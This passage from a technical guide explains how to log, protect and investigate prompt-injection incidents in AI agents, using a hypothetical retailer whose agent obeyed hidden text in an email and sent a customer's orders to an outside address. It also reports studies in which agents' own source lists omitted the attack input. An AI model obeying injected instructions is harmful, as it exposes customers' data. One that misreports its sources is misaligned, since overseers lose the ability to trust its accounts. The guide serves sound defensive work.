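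| 2 | 09:14:07 | 1 | | Detection event 58213 on in-2: score 0.94, flagged but not blocked |
| 3 | 09:14:16 | 1 | c1 | Model output: "The customer wants a copy of their orders [in-2]"; requests a search for customer 20467 |
| 4 | 09:14:16 | 3 | c1 | Order service returns 14 orders, stored as in-3; status executed |
| 5 | 09:14:17 | 1, 3, 4 | | Model input: entry 1, entry 3 and in-3 |
| 6 | 09:14:19 | 5 | c2 | Model output: requests an email containing in-3 to the outside address |
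| 7 | 09:14:19 | 6 | c2 | Detection event 58215: recipient not on the order; flagged but not blocked; status attempted |
| 8 | 09:14:20 | 6 | c2 | Mail service accepts message 5519; status executed |
| 9 | 09:14:24 | 5, 6, 8 | c3 | Agent answers the question about the parcel; mail service accepts message 5520 |
| 10 | 09:14:25 | 9 | | Run ends; memory reads: none; memory writes: none; approvals: none |

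An investigator can start with message 5519 and work backwards. The mail service's record leads to call c2, which the model requested in entry 6. Entry 5 lists everything in the model's input at that point. Only in-2 contains the outside address, so the hidden text is its only recorded source, and message 8842 is the entry point.

The entry that closes the run records "none" for memory and approvals, which is better than leaving the fields blank because, as Nian and colleagues note, a gap in a log can mean either that a step didn't happen or that nothing recorded it. If the log had no closing entry, the investigator would know the record was incomplete.

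### What happens without the binding table

In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models reading an agent's log would notice that a binding table was missing. They used saved runs from the Banking part of AgentDojo, in which agents work in a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the software had asked the agents to write a short explanation and list the labels of the inputs they relied on.

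The team selected 96 runs, half of them with an injected instruction, regardless of whether the attack had worked. In 64 of these runs, a fixed rule found an action with a suitable piece of text to trace, such as an account number. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the records to identify which earlier ones contained the text and which of those the agent had cited. They could also answer that the evidence was insufficient.

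In one case, an agent paid a bill and cited "in-3". The label referred to the bill, which was an earlier record. Readers could guess this because the bill contained the account number, but without the table matching labels to files, they could not confirm it. The only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

The answer depended on the table in 28 of the 64 cases. In the other 36, either the agent had cited nothing or no cited record could have matched. These are the results for the 28:

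| Answer | Sonnet, no table | Sonnet, with table | Luna, no table | Luna, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the evidence | 0 | 24 | 0 | 21 |
| Correctly declined to answer | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Unsupported claim | 26 | 4 | 21 | 5 |
| Other error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Without the table, Sonnet made 26 unsupported claims, 22 of which happened to be right. Luna made 21, of which 12 happened to be right. Sonnet also found every earlier occurrence of the text in all 64 cases, so it read the records accurately but guessed what the labels meant. A test that counted only correct answers would have given Sonnet credit for its 22 correct guesses.

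The table mostly improved how well the evidence supported the answers. Across all 64 cases, the number of justified answers rose from 26 to 49 for Sonnet and from 38 to 49 for Luna. The number of answers that matched the complete record rose less, from 46 to 49 for Sonnet and from 43 to 49 for Luna. When Yun and colleagues gave each of the 13 banking tasks equal weight, justified answers rose by 32 percentage points for Sonnet and 14 for Luna. The 95% intervals were wide, at 15 to 51 points for Sonnet and 0.3 to 30 for Luna.

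Replacing labels such as "in-3" with random strings did not reliably discourage guessing. In the 28 cases, Luna's unsupported claims fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26. Comparing the two readers' claims would not have caught all the guesses, because in 11 cases both made the same correct but unsupported claim.

Both readers still got 15 of the 64 cases wrong when they had the table. An ordinary program that matched text and looked up labels got every case right with the same records, and returned no answer when the table was needed but missing. The retailer should therefore use code to resolve the labels, and mark a citation as unresolved if its binding is missing.

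The study is small, with one simulated bank, one answer per reader in each condition and no human investigators. Yun and colleagues removed the tables on purpose, so the results don't indicate how often real logs lack them.

They also didn't measure what caused the agents' actions. A binding can show that an agent cited the bill, but the agent may have cited one input and acted on another. An earlier experiment on the same collection of runs was meant to test causes by removing an input and rerunning the task. Only one case qualified, and the unauthorised action didn't recur even when the input stayed in place, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of removing it.

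### The model's written reasoning

An investigator should check the model's written reasoning against other evidence. The reasoning records what the model wrote before it acted, and it can point to evidence worth checking, but it can also be wrong. In entry 3 of the retailer's log, the model cited in-2, which leads to the hidden text, but it could just as easily have cited in-1 or nothing. The model also wrote that the customer wanted the orders, although the visible email contains no such request.

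An agent's list of the sources for an action can omit the input that carried the attack. In a separate set of 54 attacked runs, Yun and colleagues found four with an unauthorised action that met their criteria for tracing it to a source. The agent's list omitted the attack input in all four, although in two of them the agent had cited that input earlier in the run. All four runs came from one model on one task, so they don't show how often such omissions happen.

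The agents' accounts showed no sign of helping the readers trace text either. When Yun and colleagues added the written explanation and source list to a plain log of tool calls, Luna's correct answers about where the text had appeared fell from 60 to 55 out of 64, and Sonnet's fell from 64 to 63. These differences are too small to show that the accounts did harm.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. Rejected plans are worth logging because a plan to email a stranger is a useful warning even if the agent abandoned it. Influence is much harder to record because the model may describe it incorrectly. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they have the surrounding code write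 every record.

Written reasoning can still be strong evidence on narrower points. If it quotes the outside address before the agent calls any tools, the model must already have processed a passage containing that address. If it doesn't mention the address, the model may or may not have processed such a passage. The log should label the reasoning as the model's own text and keep it separate from facts that code has recorded. If the provider supplies only a summary of the reasoning, the log should record that.

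### Records from outside the agent

An agent's final reply and any log it can edit are the agent's own account of what it did. *When the AI lies to its own logs*, an essay on digital forensics, calls such a log an "untrusted witness". A log written by the surrounding application is much better, but it still misses anything the agent does without going through that application. Investigators therefore need records from systems that the agent doesn't control.

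In *What to Log for AI Agent Activity*, written for ARMO, Ben Naim (2026) explains why no conventional log is enough by itself. The table combines some of Ben Naim's examples with other sources the retailer could use. Kubernetes, in the third row, is a system for running applications across many machines.

| Source | What it can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mail and order services | Which messages left and which orders the agent received | The text that led to the request |
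| Cloud audit log | That the agent's account called a model at a certain time | The prompt, and how the call relates to the rest of the run |
| Kubernetes audit log | That someone opened a command line inside the agent's container | The tools that the agent called there |
| Host | Which programs ran and which files they opened | The purpose of an encrypted request to another service |
| Network | The destination of a connection and the amount of data | The content, if the connection is encrypted |

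For run 77120, the mail service provides the best corroboration. For a programming agent, the host may be more useful. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a record that the operating system produces for a suspicious operation. It lists the program that performed the operation, the chain of programs linking it back to the agent, and any sensitive files those programs read. The agent doesn't write this record, but an attacker may still control some of the text in it, such as file names and command arguments.

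Two records corroborate each other only if they come from separate sources. If the retailer's application copies the mail service's reply into its own log, the copy and the original are a single piece of evidence. A network record of data sent to the mail service would be a second piece, though a weaker one, because it wouldn't identify the recipient.

### A minimum set and a fuller set

Ben Naim proposes a small set of records that leaves out prompts, outputs and the values of tool arguments. When an agent calls a tool to read a file, the log would record that the agent supplied a sensitive type of file path, but not the path itself. The log would also keep a hash of each model output. If someone later finds a leaked document, a matching hash can prove which model call produced it.

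This protects private data but records too little for the retailer. The investigator would know that the agent had supplied an email address but not which one, and so couldn't check whether the agent had followed the rule about recipients. The hash helps only if the investigator obtains an exact copy of the leaked text. The retailer's minimum log should therefore include the values of tool arguments.

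| Set | Records | Questions it leaves unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | The run header; an ordered list of input pieces with sources and hashes; the arguments, status and call identifier of each tool call; memory entries read and written; detector decisions and approvals; parent links and the binding table | What did a passage say, if someone has since changed or deleted the original? What data did a tool return? What did the model write before it acted? |
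| Fuller | The minimum, plus the full text of inputs, model outputs and tool results; text before and after any summary; values before and after each change; configuration changes; records from services, hosts and networks | Why did the model follow the instruction? What did the recipient do with the data? What happened on a system that nobody monitored? |

Storage is unlikely to determine how much the retailer logs. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, and their software typically wrote each one in less than a tenth of a millisecond. At ten records per run, the retailer would produce about half a gigabyte a day. If each run also added 20 kilobytes of new text, the fuller set would need another two gigabytes a day. Privacy is a stronger objection, because this text contains customers' private data. The retailer has to redact that data and limit how long it keeps the text.

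The retailer should save the full text of every run at first, and decide later which copies it can safely delete. Saving the full text only when a detector flags a run would reduce the amount of private data, but it would lose the text of the 19 injections a day that the retailer's detector is expected to miss.

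## Protecting the log and deciding how long to keep it

The log of run 77120 shows that a hidden passage in an email led to the leak of an order history. An investigator can use this evidence only if nobody has altered the log and it still exists when a customer complains. But the retailer can't keep everything for ever, because the log is full of customers' private messages.

### How a hash chain makes changes visible

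In a hash chain, each record contains a hash of the record before it. The table shows a simplified chain for the retailer's run, with invented four-character hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.

| Record | Content | Previous record's hash | This record's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent asks to email 14 orders to an outside address | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Mail service accepts message 5519 | 7c1e | b209 |
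| 3 | Run ends | b209 | 4fd8 |

Each record's hash covers the whole record, including the previous record's hash. If an intruder replaces the outside address in record 1 with the customer's own, record 1's hash changes from 7c1e to 93aa. Record 2 still contains 7c1e, so a program that recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. If the intruder also changes 7c1e to 93aa in record 2, record 2's own hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in record 3.

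An intruder who controls the whole log can correct record 3 as well. This makes the chain consistent again, but all three hashes have changed, and the latest is now, say, 05be instead of 4fd8. The retailer can detect this only if it keeps a copy of 4fd8 somewhere the intruder can't reach. Without that copy, someone could also delete record 3, and the two remaining records would pass every check.

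If each run has its own chain, an intruder can delete all of a run's records without causing a mismatch. To prevent this, the retailer could combine the final hashes of the roughly 69 runs that end each minute and send the result to a separate company. An intruder would then have at most a minute to rewrite or remove a finished run unnoticed.

### What a chain cannot show

The retailer can use a chain to check that records haven't changed since it made the outside copy, but not that they were true in the first place or that the software recorded every event. If faulty code logs a failed email as sent, the chain preserves the mistake. If the agent sends data in a way that no software logs, the chain has no gap to reveal the missing record. The retailer still has to compare its log with the mail service's records.

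*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a log format, unintentionally includes an example of the problem. A payment agent checks a recipient against a sanctions list. The log labels its record of the check as written before the check ran, but the record includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known in advance. The record would still pass every test of the hash chain.

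Digital signatures can show which program wrote a record. In Sharif's basic procedure, the records are signed with the agent's own key, so an attacker who controls the program that holds the key can sign false ones. Hood (2026) proposes a format in which the platform that operates the log signs the records instead, so that an agent can't forge its own. Signing takes little processor time. At Sharif's estimate of about two milliseconds a record, the retailer's million records a day would need about 33 minutes.

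### Who can write, read and delete

The retailer should make reading and writing the log separate permissions, because the application only has to add records and analysts only have to read them.

| | Add records | Read event records | Read full text | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and its tools | No | No | No | No |
| Application code around the agent | Yes | No | No | No |
| SOC analysts | No | Yes | For an open case | No |
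| Deletion software | A note of each deletion | Dates and holds only | No | After the retention period |
| Log administrators | No | No | No | With a second person's approval |

The agent shouldn't be able to read the log, because a hijacked agent could send other customers' messages to the attacker and old injections in the log could hijack it again. The retailer should keep the log in a separate cloud account and keep that account's credentials off the agent's machine. The application should send each record to that account immediately, since an attacker who takes over the machine can delete any records still on it.

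The retailer also has to decide what happens when the log service is down. The agent could keep answering questions about parcels while the application stores the records locally, but it should not issue refunds until logging works again. Otherwise, an attacker who overloaded the log service could steal money without leaving a lasting record.

The system should also record analysts' access to the log, because an analyst who looks up a neighbour's orders breaches that customer's privacy just as an outsider would. Each request for full text should include a case number, and someone outside the SOC should check a sample of these requests.

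Sharif recommends keeping two copies of the log: a searchable database for daily work and an append-only store, which accepts new records but doesn't allow changes. A different party, such as a compliance team, should run the append-only store, and software should compare the two copies hourly or daily. This protects against a dishonest administrator as well as an outside attacker, but the comparison won't detect false records that were sent to both copies.

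### The proposed Agent Audit Trail format

Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and the previous record's hash. Each session has its own chain of records. The last record contains a hash that covers all the earlier ones, and the operator can store a copy of it elsewhere.

The current version, from August 2026, added a field that shows whether the software wrote a record before, during or after the action. In systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the format requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, and expects another one afterwards. The retailer should also keep both records for refunds and outgoing mail. If the software crashed between the two records, the log would show that the agent had attempted the action and that its outcome was unknown.

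The format doesn't fully suit an injection investigation. It doesn't allow raw inputs and outputs in the log and records only a hash of each tool call's arguments, so an operator that wants the recipient's address has to keep it in a separate system. Its "parent" field identifies only the previous record in time, so the retailer would need another field to link an action to the records it drew on.

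Deletion is another weak point. If the retailer erased the contents of record 2 at a customer's request, record 3 would no longer match it. Sharif proposes replacing the erased record with a tombstone, which keeps the original record's hash so that checking software can accept the break. But because the next record's hash covers the original and not the tombstone's own text, an insider could replace the record of a theft with a tombstone that cites a privacy request, and the chain would still pass the check. The retailer can avoid this by storing messages separately and putting only their hashes in the chain. It can then delete a message without changing any record.

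The format is an Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which is a working document, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. The current version, 01, expires on 19 February 2027. Its first page gives the intended status as "Standards Track", but this is only the author's aim. The IETF's page for Sharif's first version, from March 2026, lists it as an individual submission with no responsible director.

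The IETF has no agreed format for auditing agents either. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request for a meeting to form a working group on the subject, which the IETF declined in July 2026. The retailer can use Sharif's ideas, but it shouldn't tell customers or auditors that its log meets an IETF standard.

### Why redaction can remove the attack

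Full prompts contain names, addresses, complaints about medical products and sometimes passwords that customers have pasted in. Anyone who steals the log gets all of this in one place. Redacting private data before storing the text reduces this risk, but it can also destroy evidence of an injection.

If software replaces every email address with "[address]", an investigator can no longer show that the agent got the outside address from the hidden passage in message 8842. A program that removes invisible characters before saving the text would delete some injections completely. A filter for passwords and keys may also remove an encoded instruction, because both look like long random strings. A language model used to redact the text could obey the injection.

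Consistent masking avoids part of the problem by replacing each address with its own token, such as "address-1", and keeping the list of tokens in a more restricted store. The investigator can then see that address-1 appears in both the hidden passage and the tool call, and that the customer's own address is address-2. Masking still misses some unusual names and hides parts of some attacks.

Passwords and keys are a special case, because an investigator rarely needs the secret itself. One Microsoft agent toolkit strips secrets from the data in its audit records. The retailer should do the same, but record which credential was in the text so that someone can revoke it after a leak.

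Hashes protect long texts much better than short ones. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse a hash of an action's full content, which is reasonable for a long email. But a plain hash barely protects a short value such as customer number 20467, because a laptop can hash all 100,000 five-digit numbers in under a second and find the match. For short values, the retailer should use a keyed hash, which nobody can test this way without the secret key.

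### What each kind of storage can still answer

The table compares four ways to store the text. In the last column, the retailer keeps the full text for 30 days and then only the minimum log, which includes tool arguments.

| Question | Full text, restricted access | Masked text | Hashes and metadata only | Full text for 30 days, then reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the hidden passage say? | Yes | Usually | Only if someone has the original | Yes for 30 days, then only with the original |
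| Where did the agent send the data? | Yes | Yes, through the list of tokens | No | Yes |
| Which other runs read the passage? | Yes, including reworded copies | Exact copies and many reworded ones | Exact copies | Reworded copies for 30 days, exact copies after that |
| Which customers should the retailer notify? | Yes | Yes, through the list of tokens | Yes, if the metadata has customer numbers | Yes |
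| Did a newly discovered kind of attack occur earlier? | Yes, by scanning old text | Usually | No | For the past 30 days |

The last question matters at the retailer because its detector is expected to miss 19 injections a day. When the team learns of a new technique, it can run an updated detector over the stored text. A store of 30 days of text would contain about 570 missed injections. Keeping 180 days would raise that to about 3,420, but the store would also hold six times as many private messages.

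The original is often still available outside the log. If customer service keeps message 8842 in its mailbox for two years, the investigator can retrieve it from there and use the hash to check that it hasn't changed. A second copy in the log then adds more privacy risk than evidence. The retailer has a better reason to keep its own copies of web pages and shared documents, because someone else can edit or delete the originals at any time.

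Deleting text from the log is not enough if copies remain in the SIEM, in backups or with the model provider. If the retailer encrypts each day's text with a different key, deleting that day's key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. To erase one customer's data early, the retailer would need a separate key for each customer. Deleting a key won't affect text that an analyst has already pasted into a case file.

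### How much space the log needs

The earlier estimate of 20 kB of new text per run assumed that the software stores each piece of text only once. If it saves the whole input for every model call, it will save the system prompt and the customer's email several times. A more cautious figure is 200 kB per run:

$$100{,}000 \times 200\text{ kB} = 20\text{ GB a day}$$

$$20\text{ GB} \times 180 = 3{,}600\text{ GB} = 3.6\text{ TB}$$

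A second full copy would double the storage needed. Sharif reports typical compression ratios of 5:1 to 10:1 for audit data, though the retailer's email text could compress less. At 5:1, the 3.6 TB would shrink to 720 GB.

Keeping full text for 30 days takes 600 GB before compression. If the reduced log takes 10 kB per run, it grows by 1 GB a day, so keeping it for the remaining 335 days of the year adds 335 GB. The total is 935 GB, compared with 7.3 TB for keeping full text all year.

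All of these amounts fit on a few ordinary disks. Cost matters more if the retailer sends the full text to its SIEM, because many SIEM vendors charge by the volume of data they receive. The retailer should send only events to the SIEM and keep the text in cheaper storage.

### Attacks planted months earlier

Memory poisoning is the best reason to keep some text much longer than 30 days. In Yang and colleagues' tests, some agents still followed an instruction planted more than 30 sessions earlier. For a customer who writes to the retailer once a week, 30 sessions is about seven months, so even a 180-day log would no longer contain the run that planted the instruction. The investigator could read the memory entry and the number of the run that wrote it, but could not find out which message it came from or who else had received that message.

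The retailer should keep the full text of any run that wrote to memory for as long as the entry exists, and for 30 days after its deletion. The same rule should cover any entries the agent later copied from that one. If 2% of runs write to memory, a year of their text takes up about 146 GB. Keeping every run for a year would solve the same problem, but it would also preserve millions of messages that never reached memory.

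The retailer can also delete memory entries sooner. If each entry expires after 90 days, and any copy keeps the original's expiry date, no planted instruction can stay in memory for seven months. The agent would forget returning customers' older preferences, but the retailer would hold less private data in memory and in the log.

A draft European standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, also supports basing retention on how long harm takes to discover. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. It concerns harm to health or fundamental rights, so it would not cover a mistaken refund. The draft is still out for comment and could change.

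### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has three articles on logs, which apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, as reproduced by the European Commission, says these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. It doesn't require anyone to store full prompts.

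Article 19 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless another law sets a different one (activeMind.legal). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system (appliedAI Institute).

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and a year later for products covered by Annex I, but the European Union postponed both dates in a 2026 amending regulation.

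| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Recruitment, credit scoring, remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, and their safety components | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For some products in the second row, the Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where other EU law gives equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify which.

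An agent that answers questions about parcels and issues refunds is very unlikely to be high-risk, so the retailer probably has no logging duty under these articles. The CV-scoring software that David C described would be covered, because recruitment is in Annex III. Its operator should log more than Article 12 requires, since a list of events may include the software's approval of a candidate but not the hidden line that caused it.

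Sharif's draft is unreliable on the law. It wrongly gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duties and wrongly attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12. It also describes the CEN draft as a transparency standard and ISO/IEC 24970 as an AI life-cycle standard, although both are about logging. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) noted in June that neither standard was final. Operators should therefore not use Sharif's compliance checklist as evidence that they meet the Act.

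### Setting the retention period

Data-protection law is a reason to keep the log for less time. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), like the British version, allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. It sets no fixed period, so the retailer has to choose one and justify it. The AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't override this rule, because Article 19 makes the minimum subject to data-protection law. The amending regulation also confirms that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected.

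The six-month minimum covers logs of events and not necessarily the full text, so the two laws conflict less than they seem to. The operator of a high-risk system could delete most prompts after 30 days and keep the event log for six months or longer, as long as that log still meets Article 12. The retailer's agent isn't high-risk, so the retailer can't cite the six-month minimum and has to justify retention by its own security needs.

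It could start with these periods:

| Records | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of ordinary runs | 30 days | Late complaints and searches for newly discovered attacks |
| Full text of runs that wrote to memory | Until 30 days after the entry and its copies are gone | Planted instructions can act months later |
| Reduced log | One year | Tracing recipients and affected customers |
| Evidence in an open case | Until the case and any legal claim end | Deletion would destroy the evidence |

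The 30-day and one-year figures are judgements, and the retailer should check them against its own cases. For each attack discovered late, it can record how many days passed between the run and the discovery. If a quarter of these attacks take more than 30 days to discover, the 30-day period is too short. If nobody has needed text older than two weeks, keeping it for 30 days is hard to justify. These records will omit attacks that nobody discovered because the text had already been deleted, so a short list of late discoveries is weak evidence for a shorter period.

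Deletion software should check for an open case before it removes anything. For example, if the retailer opens a case about message 8842 on day 29, the software has to preserve all seven runs that read the hidden passage, not just run 77120. A customer may also ask the retailer to erase their messages while the case is open. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse where it needs the data for a legal claim, but only for the relevant messages.

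## Investigating a suspected injection after the fact

After the first review, the retailer knows that its agent leaked two customers' orders and that seven emails carried the same hidden passage. It doesn't yet know how the attacker chose the customers, what else the agent revealed or whether other runs also leaked data. An investigator has to answer these questions from records, often days later, when some of the content has changed.

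### The order of work

1. **Preserve the records.** Save whatever the first review missed, and suspend any scheduled deletion that would affect the evidence.
2. **Fix the scope.** Decide which agents, accounts, services and dates to examine.
3. **Establish what the agent accessed.** List the data it retrieved separately from the data it had permission to retrieve.
4. **Trace back to the entry point.** Follow the links from the harmful action to the content that supplied its details, then find out how that content arrived.
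5. **Trace forward to every effect.** Start again from the malicious content and follow every later action, message and memory write, including those that look normal.
6. **Find other runs that met the same content.** Search by more than one value, because attackers change their wording.
7. **State what stays unknown.** Say which records are missing and which conclusions depend on them.

An investigator has to trace back before tracing forward, because they can't list everything that followed from the entry point until they know what it was. They also need to repeat the work for each new run found in step 6, preserving its records and tracing its effects.

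The investigation should cover changes to the AI system itself. AWS recommends looking for removed guardrails, altered application code and tampering with the logging settings. If someone turned logging off for an hour, investigators can't infer anything from a lack of suspicious records for that hour.

In June 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for investigating its Copilot assistant and Azure AI services in three steps: scope, context and signal. Investigators first establish the scope by finding out who used the AI system, when, and through which services. They then establish the context by checking what the system accessed, what data it may have exposed and whether this fits expected behaviour. Last, they weigh the detection signals, such as a flagged injection or an alert about exposed credentials. For agents, they also check how each one was configured, what data it could access and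 whether it used that access as expected.

It is sensible to examine the signals last, because someone who starts from a flag may interpret every later record as part of an attack. But Microsoft's records are, in its own description, "metadata-first", meaning that they mainly contain identity, time and resource. Such records can show that an assistant opened a file, but not the instruction that led it to do so. The retailer's investigator therefore also needs the text of the emails.

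### Reconstructing the retailer's leak

The analyst has already saved the seven emails and the logs of the runs that read them. If the earliest email arrived on the afternoon of 16 November and the hold on mail to new addresses began at 10:05 the next morning, the investigation should start with the period between those times. The investigator should also search records from before that period, because the attacker may have tried other wording first.

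The order service's own records confirm that run 77120 retrieved 14 orders for customer 20467. The agent could have searched any customer's orders, but it made only this search. The mail service's copy of message 5519 contains all 14 orders, so they left the company. If the mail service had kept only each message's recipient and size, the investigator could have shown that the agent retrieved the orders and sent a message, but not that the message contained them.

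The audit log shows that the hidden text of message 8842 was the only source of the outside address, but the investigator also has to find the source of the customer number. If the number appears in the visible question about the parcel, and the other six emails each name a different real customer, the attacker must have had seven customer numbers before sending anything. They could have come from an earlier leak or from discarded parcel labels. The agent's log doesn't show which, so the investigator has to look elsewhere.

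Tracing forward from message 8842 leads to the leaked orders and also to message 5520, the ordinary-looking reply about the parcel. If that reply went to the sender, whose address matches no customer, it told a stranger when customer 20467's parcel would arrive. The five runs that ignored the hidden instruction and "answered normally" may have exposed five more customers' delivery details in the same way. An investigator who traced only the obviously harmful actions would miss these possible disclosures.

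The search for other runs should use the outside address as well as the hidden passage. Suppose the mail service has records of three messages to that address, but only two of the seven runs sent one. The third message came from a run on 15 November that a search for the original passage could not have found, because the email the agent read contained a reworded instruction.

Before calling this an injection, the investigator should test other explanations.

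| Explanation | What the investigator would expect to find | What the records show for run 77120 |
|---|---|---|
| The customer really asked for this | A request in the visible text, or confirmation from the customer | The visible text asks only about a parcel; customer 20467, contacted at the address on file, did not write it |
| The model made a mistake without any attack | An address that is garbled or comes from harmless content | The exact address appears only in the hidden text |
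| Someone stole the agent's credentials | A sent message with no matching tool call | Message 5519 matches call c2 |
| An earlier run planted the instruction | A memory read before the call | The log records no memory reads |
| The retailer was testing its own detector | A test label and a dummy customer | No label, and a real customer |

Model error is often hard to rule out. If the agent had sent one customer's orders to another customer whose details were also in its input, a mix-up would be at least as likely as an attack. Here the long, unusual address makes coincidence very unlikely.

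A single tool call can also have more than one cause. A customer might ask the agent to send an invoice to her accountant while hidden text in an attachment supplies a different address. Her request would explain why the agent sent the invoice but not why it used that address, so the investigator should check the source of each argument separately.

The final account should separate confirmed facts from inferences. The retailer has confirmed through the mail service that three order histories reached the outside address. It has strong grounds to infer, but has not confirmed, that the hidden text caused the agent to send them. It still doesn't know who sent the emails, where the customer numbers came from or what the recipient did with the data. It can search the past year of its log for the outside address, but only the past 30 days for reworded copies of the hidden passage.

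### Automatic diagnosis with AgentTriage

Software can do part of this reconstruction if the log has explicit links. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that diagnoses a finished run without using a language model.

An adapter for each agent runtime (the software that runs the agent) converts its records into 13 types of event. These include content arriving, a tool call, a tool result, a memory write, a guardrail's decision and a human approval step. AgentTriage links two events only for one of these reasons:

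- one event names the other as its parent
- both carry the same call identifier
- the runtime recorded that a value from one event went into an argument of the other

Closeness in time and matching text are not enough. The program then selects one action, follows the links backwards from it and compares it with a policy the operator wrote before the run. The policy lists the permitted kinds of action, the limits on their arguments and whether a human must confirm them. Writing it in advance prevents an investigator from deciding what was forbidden after seeing what happened.

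Every claim in the diagnosis must cite the events that support it, and the program abstains when required evidence is missing. For example, it never counts a request with no recorded result as executed.

Ying and colleagues tested the program on 120 staged cases from five runtimes. It got 103 cases (85.8%) fully right, meaning that the action, its status, its relevant arguments, the policy outcome and the required evidence were all correct. It lacked support for 3.6% of its individual claims. The best alternative, a language model with the same records and output format, got 68.3% of the cases fully right. The agents worked with harmless test files and local servers, and they attempted or executed a forbidden action in only 30 of the 120 cases. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the program would perform on a busy company's logs.

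The retailer would need to change how AgentTriage selects actions, so that it runs once for every refund and outgoing message. As published, it diagnoses the run's latest completed action that affects something outside the model. In run 77120, that is the reply about the parcel, which the mail service accepted four seconds after the leaked orders. If the policy permits ordinary replies, AgentTriage would classify the run as harmless.

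The ban on matching text is also stricter than the retailer needs. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to write to a protected file. The file's path appears in both the request and the tool call, but the runtime didn't record whether one supplied the other, so the program makes no claim about a link. This caution is right for a common value such as "yes", but a human investigator can reasonably infer the source of an outside address that appears in only one place, as long as the report calls it an inference.

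The rule about timing has an exception for the Agent Zero runtime. When a record there doesn't list a parent event, the adapter treats the previous event as the parent, so some links depend on time order.

### Why a repeatable conclusion can still be wrong

AgentTriage always produces the same diagnosis from the same records, software version and policy. In a dispute, an auditor can therefore recompute the result and check each claim without trusting the original investigator or rerunning a model.

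Repeating the calculation doesn't test whether the records are complete. Suppose the retailer's agent emailed the orders through a second channel that no developer had connected to the log. The log would contain only a search for orders and a reply about a parcel, so AgentTriage would find nothing forbidden each time it ran.

Abstention wouldn't help either, because the program can abstain only when it can tell that something is missing. It can detect a request recorded without a result, but if the software recorded neither, there is no gap to find. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only recorded events. As with a hash chain, only an outside record, such as the mail service's, would reveal the missing email.

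### Finding the entry point in an application's code

Many applications keep much less detailed logs than the retailer's. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents a tool called Origin for cases in which the log describes broad steps, such as planning or fetching a web page, but not the function calls that carried them out. The paper defines the entry point narrowly, as the function call in the source code that first brought the malicious content into the application.

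The paper's motivating case involves GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that writes research reports. A user complains that one report contains false information. The log lists the task, the research plan, the addresses of web pages and the requests to a language model. From the log, the analyst rules out model error and manipulated web pages, and suspects a poisoned document in the user's collection of reference files. The paper treats the log as sufficient for these conclusions, which seems generous because a page's address doesn't show what the page contained.

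The analyst then uses static taint analysis, which traces from the source code where the data returned by each function call could flow. This gives 1,895 candidate entry points. Removing code paths that don't match the log leaves 1,518, a reduction of only 20%. Cai and colleagues estimate that checking the rest by hand would take hours, because an analyst can rarely tell from the names in the code whether a function reads a reference file, a web page or a settings file.

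Origin groups functions by the kind of information they handle: incoming requests, planning and outside actions, stored knowledge and memory, or prompt assembly. Developers label the functions that read or write this information directly, which made up between 2.4% and 8.9% of functions in the tests, and rules extend the labels to the rest. The analyst can then query whether data from stored knowledge can reach a prompt, and whether data from that prompt can reach an output file. A second query traces the exact path between two points in the code.

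An analyst using Origin found the correct entry point in all eight incidents, across five applications. The first query left between 6% and 36% of the original graph to inspect. Cai and colleagues also tested whether three existing code-analysis tools could confirm the correct entry point when given it. Two failed on all eight incidents, and the third succeeded on one.

This is good evidence that the grouping helps, but the paper doesn't measure how long analysts took with and without Origin. Its human study had four participants and tested only the labelling step.

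Origin returns possible paths through the code, so the analyst needs other evidence to determine which one the data took. In the GPT-Researcher case, the second query returned four paths. It identified a line of code that loads documents, but not which document was poisoned. If the application had logged the file name at that line, the user could delete the right file. Otherwise, the developers would know where to add a log statement.

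Cai and colleagues restrict Origin to predefined workflows, where the application's code sets the order of the steps. They exclude agents whose model chooses each step while running, because the code alone isn't enough to identify which tool brought in the malicious data. The retailer's agent chooses its own tools, so the retailer has to rely on its log.

### When the attack and the harm fall in different runs

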